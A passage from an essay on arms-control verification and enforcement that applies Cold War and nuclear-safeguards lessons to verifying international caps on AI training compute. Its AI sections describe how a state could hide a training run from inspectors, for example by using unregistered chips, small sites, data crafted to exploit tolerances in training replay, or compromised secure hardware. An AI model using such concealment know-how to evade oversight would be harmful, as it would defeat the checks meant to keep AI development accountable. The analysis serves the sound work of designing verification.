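Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. Jimmy Carter's administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed a correction but chose one about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 and say the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40. With a correction of 0.2, a lawful test near the limit would often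 look like a serious breach. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sides with those who accused Moscow of violations. It objects that Carter's officials avoided confronting Moscow by changing the formula for estimating yields, after which tests that had looked like 300 kilotons counted as legal. The suspicion was understandable, since the correction came just when it was useful to a government that wanted to limit testing. The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had also grown markedly after the treaty's first two years, as if Moscow had stopped observing the limit. But the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a similar pattern had occurred before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic.

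Other good evidence also supported the correction and did not depend on trusting Moscow. In 1965 the United States had exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave an estimated yield of 300 kilotons. Surface waves provided another check because they largely bypass the hot rock. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as high as surface waves did.

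Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh still found that several of the largest tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, above the limit of 150. They thought small errors in the curves or differences in the rock might explain this. The Office of Technology Assessment printed another calculation, which gave an average of 150 kilotons for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. The Office also found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit, as did about as many American tests when measured in the same way. If a country tests at exactly the limit, random error will make roughly half its tests appear to exceed it.

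Defence officials nevertheless told Congress that random error left room for cheating. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, and warned that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring over 600. A state planning several such tests could not expect all of them to measure that low. An incorrect allowance for geology was more serious because it shifted every estimate in the same direction, so averaging over more tests would not remove the error.

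The treaty included a way to reduce this error. On ratification, each side was to give the other geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, which would have let seismologists fit a proper curve. Senators hesitated to ratify because the yields were uncertain, but without ratification the two sides did not have to exchange the data that would have helped reduce that uncertainty. The exchange would not have satisfied everyone, since the treaty provided no independent way to confirm the reported yields.

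Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to measure the explosions on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other try its methods on one test. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, cites a *New York Times* report that the American team measured the Soviet explosion on site at 115 kilotons and the Soviet team measured it at 122. From seismic waves alone, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons.

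At the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to be an American violation of the limit. Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons, using the method that Washington had called unreliable. American officials insisted that the explosion was below the limit, and they were probably right, since CORRTEX could easily be wrong by that much.

One well-measured explosion supports the corrected curves that seismologists used to judge earlier ones, but it cannot prove that every earlier one was legal. Using those curves, Sykes found that the largest underground test at the disputed part of the site was 193 kilotons, in 1973, before the treaty existed. The scientists who cleared the Soviet Union were not all independent of one another, since van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Sykes sat on its advisory panel. However, the Livermore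 laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and depended on testing them, also concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

Both countries therefore seem to have kept to 150 kilotons through 14 years of disputed measurements. This is strong evidence against the view that an unverified threshold is worthless, although the parties had given up little and could have noticed large or repeated violations. The treaty was much less successful at reassuring anyone. Van der Vink and Paine blame politics more than seismology, because the institutions that judged whether a test ban was verifiable often wanted to continue testing. If so, better instruments would have weakened the case against a complete ban, but those institutions would still have wanted to oppose it.

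### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, shows what can happen when a party badly wants the forbidden weapon. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that had no peaceful justification. The limit depended on purpose, which is hard to observe. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and defensive research requires samples of the same diseases. The convention did not set up a body of inspectors. A member that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

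The Soviet government had helped negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes founded shortly after the signing. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not understand how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

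Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had given up their own weapons. Without inspections they had no easy way to check, so mutual suspicion may have helped to keep the programme going, as the argument implies. Proof of American compliance probably would not have been enough to stop it, because a military that expected an advantage from these weapons might have wanted them even more if its rival had none.

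The United States could not inspect Soviet laboratories either, but there is no good evidence that it resumed making biological weapons. Nixon had renounced them in 1969, before the convention existed, because his administration saw no security benefit in keeping them. Both superpowers were under the same rule without inspections, and the main difference was how much they wanted the weapons.

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification. It would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits, and would have allowed investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would expose companies' secrets and research on biological defence. Supporters thought that even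 imperfect visits would make a large weapons programme harder to hide.

The Soviet case suggests that both had a point. An inspector could have visited a Biopreparat institute and found nothing that vaccine research could not explain. But a programme with tens of thousands of staff would have had to keep up a convincing cover story at dozens of sites for years, and one careless answer could have prompted further questions. The American objection is more persuasive for a small programme than for one as large as the Soviet programme.

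### Limits without inspectors

SALT I is a common counterexample to the claim that thresholds need verification. Nixon and Brezhnev signed its agreements in May 1972, about six weeks after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. One agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and limited those on submarines. It provided for no inspectors. Each side monitored the other with its own national technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other side's monitoring or hide launchers from it. Both sides broadly kept to the limits, and a joint commission dealt with complaints.

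SALT I shows that a limit can do without inspectors, but satellites still verified it. Missile silos take a long time to build and are hard to hide from a camera overhead. Each side could therefore see the other's silos, but it could see almost nothing of what the other did with its fermenters. The same governments made SALT I and the Biological Weapons Convention in the same spring, with little trust in either case, and SALT I, which they could check from space, fared much better.

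Relying on satellites also restricted what the agreement could cover, because satellite images showed how many silos a country had but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries then fitted several warheads to many of their missiles.

Some bans last with even less verification because hardly anyone wants to break them. A 1977 convention forbids modifying the environment, such as by changing the weather, to harm an enemy, and it has no inspectors. The best-known attempt, American cloud-seeding during the Vietnam War, had produced uncertain results, so states gave up little by signing. For the same reason, the convention has probably prevented little. It may become more useful if the technology improves, but members will then have more reason to break it and to want proof that others have not.

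A threshold can therefore be useful without verification, but the lack of verification does the most damage when the parties strongly want what they have forbidden and can hide it. The Soviet biological programme met both conditions, while a nuclear test slightly over the limit offered little gain and carried some risk of exposure. States and companies want more capable AI far more than either superpower wanted a 200-kiloton test, so the long survival of the 150-kiloton limit is weak evidence that an unverified cap on AI would hold.

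## How much verification is enough

No verification system catches every violation, so the parties need a standard for how good it has to be. A common one is that verification is adequate if it would probably detect any violation large enough to matter, early enough for the other parties to respond. Verification can fall short on size, probability or timing alone. In the 1980s Western seismometers would have detected a series of 300-kiloton Soviet tests almost at once, but they could not show whether a single test was 150 kilotons or 175. That was adequate, because an extra 25 kilotons would have given the Soviet Union very little. By contrast, Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme more than 15 years too late.

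How large a violation must be to matter depends on what the violator gains from it. One secret training run could produce the model that an AI agreement was meant to prevent, so a cap on training leaves much less room for error than a cap on nuclear test yields did.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has put numbers on this standard. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. The agency's 2022 glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during processing. The agency also estimates the "conversion time", or how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

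| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

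The agency now draws up a separate plan for each state, so the detection goals apply only to states where it has not been able to rule out undeclared nuclear material.

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a state needs to turn the material into bomb parts. It does for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, but not for metal. A state could have its bomb parts ready in ten days, and inspectors could discover the theft 20 days later and still meet their one-month goal. The conversion times assume a worst case in which the state has already built its workshops, practised with dummy parts and assembled everything else the bomb needs. For the most dangerous material, a one-month goal gives timely warning only if the state is less prepared than that.

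Measuring quantity is also hard, because large plants handle plutonium as liquids and powders, which can't be counted. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and its instruments are accurate to 1%, its books can be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without anyone cheating. Inspectors therefore use cameras and seals too. They also look for undeclared material, which the agency took much more seriously after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

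State B faces a similar problem in inspecting State A's data centres. In their agreement, the equivalent of a significant quantity is 10²⁶ operations, and the equivalent of conversion time is the length of the training run, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips and 290 days on 10,000. Monthly inspections would catch a run on 10,000 chips with most of the work still to do, but a run on 100,000 could start and finish between two visits.

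The power meters have the same weakness as the instruments at the plutonium plant. B estimated that A's site performed 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and a 5% error in that figure is about 1.6 × 10²⁵. An error of that size could not conceal a run of 10²⁶ operations, but it could conceal one of 10²⁵, the threshold Anthropic now recommends. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but requires more precise accounting. B would also have to keep revising its numbers because the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is today.

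### False alarms

When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces more false alarms than true ones. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 data-centre reports, 10 of which conceal a forbidden run. Their check flags 90% of dishonest reports and 5% of honest ones. It will flag 9 dishonest reports and about 50 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged reports are dishonest.

More generally, let *p* be the fraction of reports that are dishonest, *d* the fraction of dishonest reports that the check flags, and *f* the fraction of honest reports that it flags. The probability that a flagged report is dishonest is

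*pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

When *p* is small, reducing *f* helps much more than raising *d*. A check that caught all ten dishonest reports would still flag about 50 honest ones.

Using several checks can make this better or worse, depending on how the inspectors combine them. The next table assumes that every check is as accurate as the one above and that the checks' errors are independent.

| Inspectors act on an alarm from | Dishonest reports flagged, of 10 | Honest reports flagged, of 990 | Chance that a flagged report is dishonest |
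|---|---|---|---|
| The only check | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Either of two checks | 9.9 | 97 | 9% |
| Any of six checks | 10 | 262 | 4% |
| Both of two checks | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |

If inspectors accused a state after a single alarm, most of the states they accused would be innocent. If they waited for two alarms, they would miss about a fifth of violations. They could instead ask questions after one alarm and demand a closer look after two. Baker and colleagues propose escalating steps that would work roughly this way.

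The calculation is too optimistic if the checks tend to fail together. In a heatwave, cooling equipment may draw so much power that every meter at a site falsely indicates unreported work. A second alarm then adds almost no evidence to the first. American estimates of Soviet tests had this problem because they all relied on the same incorrect allowance for geology.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

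More access would reduce these errors, but states have good reasons to refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, when doing so could often give them the same balance of power more cheaply. They think the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that the state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. An inspector who confirms the number of missiles at a base may also learn where they are and how to destroy them.

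A state needs a minimum level of access to believe that its rival is complying, and the rival can tolerate only a maximum level before inspection becomes more dangerous to it than an arms race. Agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the Gulf War. Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would discover how weak the Soviet Union was fits the theory well.

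Secrecy does not explain every failure. The US Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons in 1963, and inspections that exposed no secrets would not have changed their minds. Technology can also move both limits. Satellites made SALT I possible by letting each side count the other's silos without entering its bases.

Agreements differ greatly in how much access they provide. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 of them from 0 to 100, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala. They gave the most weight to how many verification methods an agreement includes and how deeply inspectors can look. They gave less weight to whether inspections are automatic or a state can delay or refuse them, and to how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The inspectors' independence and the use of national technical means counted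 for less still.

START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69. Its successor, New START, scored 56.84, and the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles scored 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the US treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia to symmetry, since each side had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks. Symmetry may also have made the loss of secrets easier to accept, because each side learned about as much as it revealed.

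The scores measure what a treaty provides for, not how likely inspectors were to catch a violation, how soon they would have caught it, or whether anyone would have responded. They also don't reflect how easy a violation is to hide, so a treaty limiting missile silos could score the same as one limiting germs. The Antarctic Treaty lets its members inspect one another's stations at any time, yet it scored 17.35, slightly less than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The ranking also depends on the chosen weights, which users can change in an online tool that Wan and colleagues built.

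For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements and inspections triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data. This forecast is probably right. But they also conclude from the older treaties that depth of access is one of the features that matter most, so the AI agreements that are easiest to negotiate may provide too little access.

### Counting chips and finding the rest

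Two overviews from July 2025 assess how far technology could improve these prospects. One is by Baker and colleagues. In the other, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate several kinds of agreement as they stood in 2025 and as they might stand after five years of serious effort:

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
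|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A cap on training limits what data centres may compute. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses of AI. These assumptions make their "yes" after five years more encouraging, but that answer depends on governments making the effort.

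B's inspectors would start by counting chips. A would give them a register of its AI chips with serial numbers and locations, and they would visit the sites and ask to see some of the chips listed. If A had secretly moved 5% of the chips at a site, a random sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. At a site with 100,000 chips, the missing 5,000 would need about 19 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations but 58 days for one of 10²⁵.

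Sampling works only for chips on the register. To find the others, inspectors would have to compare the register with records of how many chips the factories made and who bought them. This looks feasible for new chips, but chips sold before the agreement are a bigger problem. The roughly 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner would be enough for 45 clusters as large as the one in A.

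A state could keep unregistered chips in a secret building or in an unlisted part of a declared data centre. Inspectors already on site have a fair chance of noticing an extra hall full of servers. A secret building is easy to find only if it is large. If each chip with its cooling draws 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, and the substations and cooling plant for that load are hard to disguise. A thousand chips need 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six main approaches. Harack and colleagues think outside observation can show how much a state is investing in computing and electricity, but not what its computers are doing.

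Intelligence agencies can already look for smaller sites without A's consent, by recruiting agents, intercepting messages and breaking into networks. But B may not be able to show its evidence without exposing its methods, in which case other countries would have to take its word.

### Checking what declared chips compute

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are computing. Checking this is the least developed part of AI verification. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches and expect that cheats could get around all three until engineers make substantial progress.

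The simplest approach is to measure a data centre from outside its chips, as B did when it compared power-meter readings with A's declared jobs. To check the jobs themselves, inspectors can repeat small parts of them. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each one from the copy saved at its start, using the declared data and code, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

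If A had invented 5% of the intervals, repeating 60 intervals would have a 95% chance of exposing the fraud, the same as in the search for missing chips. In a run of 10²⁶ operations divided into 10,000 intervals, 60 intervals are 0.6% of the work, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat in about 17 days.

Both sides would have to trust that cluster, and nobody has yet built one for this purpose. Repeating such calculations can also give slightly different results, because the order of additions affects the rounding. Inspectors must allow for these differences, and A might design data or code that exploits the allowance.

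A second approach uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. Taps would reveal more than power meters do. Engineers could fit some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest versions need new equipment around the chips. Researchers still have to work out how to prove from the copied data that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared.

The remaining technical approach relies on the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which can then keep a signed record of what the chip does. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties combine secrets without showing them to each other:

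1. A and B both read the program that will carry out the test and agree to it.
2. A supplies its model and B supplies its test questions, both encrypted so that only that program, on that hardware, can use them.
3. The chip runs the program and signs the result.
4. B receives only the result, which may be no more than "pass" or "fail".

This is the most direct technical answer to Coe and Vaynman, because B could learn whether A complied and almost nothing else. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted an early version with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy nonprofit, to run confidential safety evaluations. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions, and one used for a treaty would have to withstand a government with its own chip experts and years of private access to the hardware. B must also trust whoever made the chip. China might suspect that an American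 chip has a back door, and the United States would have the same worry about one from Huawei.

Harack and colleagues outline a scheme that relies less on trusting existing chips. Technicians would install purpose-built verification devices in each country's data centres. The two countries would also build a data centre together, and both would examine it before it ran the confidential tests. Harack and colleagues think such a system could work within a few years of serious effort.

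How much verification B needs depends on the rule. If A had promised to switch its chips off, power meters might be nearly enough, because idle chips use far less electricity than busy ones. A cap on training is harder to check if A may still serve millions of customers, because both activities use chips heavily and inspectors must tell them apart. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a cap, but much harder to agree on.

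### Asking the staff

Governments can set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews without new technology. A whistleblower might report a hidden data centre, a false declaration or a secret training run, so one programme can cover every kind of violation. Interviewers can put the same questions to many employees and look for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues consider both methods close to ready but are unsure how well either would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

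If 500 people know about a secret run, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the probability that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If only 20 people know, the probability falls to about 10%. Companies now use AI agents for much of their programming and research, so a secret project may need fewer human accomplices than it would have a few years ago.

Even the larger figure may be too hopeful, because it assumes that people decide independently. None of the tens of thousands of people in the Soviet biological programme gave the West a clear picture of its size until 1989. The state chose its staff carefully, told most of them little and could punish anyone who talked. A promise of asylum might encourage some employees to come forward, but it does little for someone whose family cannot leave. Interviews work best when staff can speak without a minder,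 which a state with a secret project is unlikely to allow.

### Redactions at Anthropic

The conflict between access and secrecy arises between companies and the public as well as between states. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". It says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious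 actors.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. At 1.3 times, a year brings about 16 months of progress at the old rate, and at three times it brings three years. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers could not check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to METR, Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR shared its main conclusions freely, and it was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also said that much of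 the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same evidence might have reached a different figure.

The private material changed the picture in at least one respect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR read the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

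*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR's longer investigation gave its staff far more access, but the public account of it had far more gaps. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit Coe and Vaynman's argument, since a more thorough inspection uncovers more that the inspected party wants to protect.

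Some readers still drew large conclusions from METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day that commercial secrecy did not rule out showing the report to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

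Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily and no treaty governed the visit, so the case is only a rough guide to inspections between states. METR's disclosures about the redactions guarded against one kind of false assurance by showing readers how much they were taking on trust. Confidential computing would not have removed the need for trust. A program can report whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but estimating how far AI has accelerated a company's research takes judgement about conflicting evidence, which nobody can reduce to "pass" or "fail". Unlike Byrne's committee, a rival government asking for the same evidence would be competing with Anthropic.

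## When violations are found and little follows

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, published an article called "After Detection—What?" Diplomats were arguing about how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed, and Iklé thought they had neglected what would happen once inspectors caught a violator. His 1960 RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) quotes the article's warning that a violator might believe it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

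Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the balance of forces to what it would have been without the agreement, for example when the injured country resumes its own tests. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than it would have been without the agreement. Restoration alone is a poor deterrent because a violator that is caught loses only what it gained. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose a violation is worth 10 units to a state if nobody notices, and inspectors catch it 90% of the time. If the response only cancels the gain, the state can still expect 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit from cheating. If a state that is caught also loses 2 units, its expected return falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it does better by complying.

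That holds only if the punishment happens, which Iklé doubted. The injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and it might not want to jeopardise its other policies. He expected sanctions to be hard to sustain and people around the world to forget the violation quickly.

A violator loses what it gained only if other states obtain convincing evidence, attribute the violation to the right party, decide to act, and respond effectively.

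### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, but it did not accept full inspections until April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the resulting waste. The two did not match, and the analysis pointed to several operations rather than one. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the agency (IAEA, 1993). He could not say whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

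The waste offered a way to find out. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite photographs showed two probable waste stores. One was a building whose lower storey was now hidden behind landscaping, and the other was a site that North Korea had covered with earth and planted with trees.

Evidence and attribution had worked well, but the political decision went badly. North Korea refused a special inspection of the two sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach and referred the case to the Security Council. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to comply. It imposed no penalty. In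 May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that made the fuel's history almost impossible to reconstruct. When the United States proposed sanctions in June, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war.

Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and negotiations produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its reactors and its separation plant. In return the United States promised to arrange deliveries of fuel oil and two modern power reactors costing about $4 billion. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores. Fischer interprets this as Washington paying to stop North Korea from producing more plutonium and accepting that it would not know how much the country already had.

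This was a feeble punishment, but it may still have been a good bargain. North Korea was building a larger reactor, due for completion in 1995, that could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the freeze left it unfinished. If the reactor had opened on time and worked as designed, it would have produced roughly 300 kilograms by the end of 2002, or nearly 40 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Roberts also notes that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea.

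In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped delivering the fuel oil. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. China prevented the Security Council from considering whether the withdrawal was legal, as Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) report in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. The IAEA referred the case to the Council again in February, and the Council passed it to legal experts without setting a timetable.

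The Council first imposed sanctions in July 2006, after North Korea tested several missiles. North Korea exploded its first nuclear device that October. From then on the Council was willing to act, but its responses did not work. Koch and colleagues attribute this to the government's willingness to let its people suffer severe hardship, and to the country's trade with China and on the black market.

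### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. The convention bans all chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships carried the most dangerous away for destruction, but attacks with chlorine and sarin continued.

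Attribution was harder in Syria than in North Korea because both the government and its opponents were fighting in the places where people had inhaled gas. The OPCW's investigators could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to say who. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. From August 2016 the investigation blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks, and later for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the findings, and as a permanent member of the Council it could block both sanctions and the investigation itself. It joined China in vetoing sanctions in February 2017, and that November it vetoed the renewal of the investigation, which then closed.

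In 2018 the OPCW's members avoided the veto on attribution by voting to let the organisation identify those responsible itself. Its new team reported in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. On 21 April 2021 a two-thirds majority suspended Syria's voting rights and barred it from holding office, which AFP's *Syria stripped of rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2021) describes as the organisation's first such penalty. Members could do little more by themselves. The OPCW cannot expel a member, according to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*, though it can recommend joint measures to other states or take a grave case to the UN, where Russia had its veto. Reuters (2026) calls the loss of rights "largely symbolic", and it was unlikely to matter much to a government that had gassed its opponents to help it win a civil war.

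Some governments acted without the Council. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later it joined Britain and France in further strikes after a chlorine attack in Douma. The first strike did not end chemical attacks, but it may have made Syrian commanders more wary of using sarin.

Syria's behaviour changed after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the OPCW restored the country's voting rights on 9 July 2026. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the new government was willing to destroy previously hidden munitions, so Syria's 2013 declaration had been incomplete. Roberts had observed a quarter of a century earlier that governments had rarely restored compliance without a change of regime.

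### The INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspections ended in 2001 because the negotiators had thought ten years of checks would be enough after the last missiles were destroyed. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own.

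American officials were confident of their evidence that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they were reluctant to share it. They did not publicly identify the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, and NATO's members did not jointly endorse the charge until December 2018. Russia had deployed the missile by then. Barack Obama's administration had relied mainly on diplomatic pressure. Donald Trump's administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August.

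The political decision therefore took five years. The response, withdrawal, was restorative in Iklé's sense, since it freed the United States to build similar missiles but left Russia with the ones it had. It may even have suited Russia, which no longer had to pretend that its missile was legal. Besides punishing Russia, the United States was also concerned about China, which had many missiles of this kind and had never been bound by the treaty.

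### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

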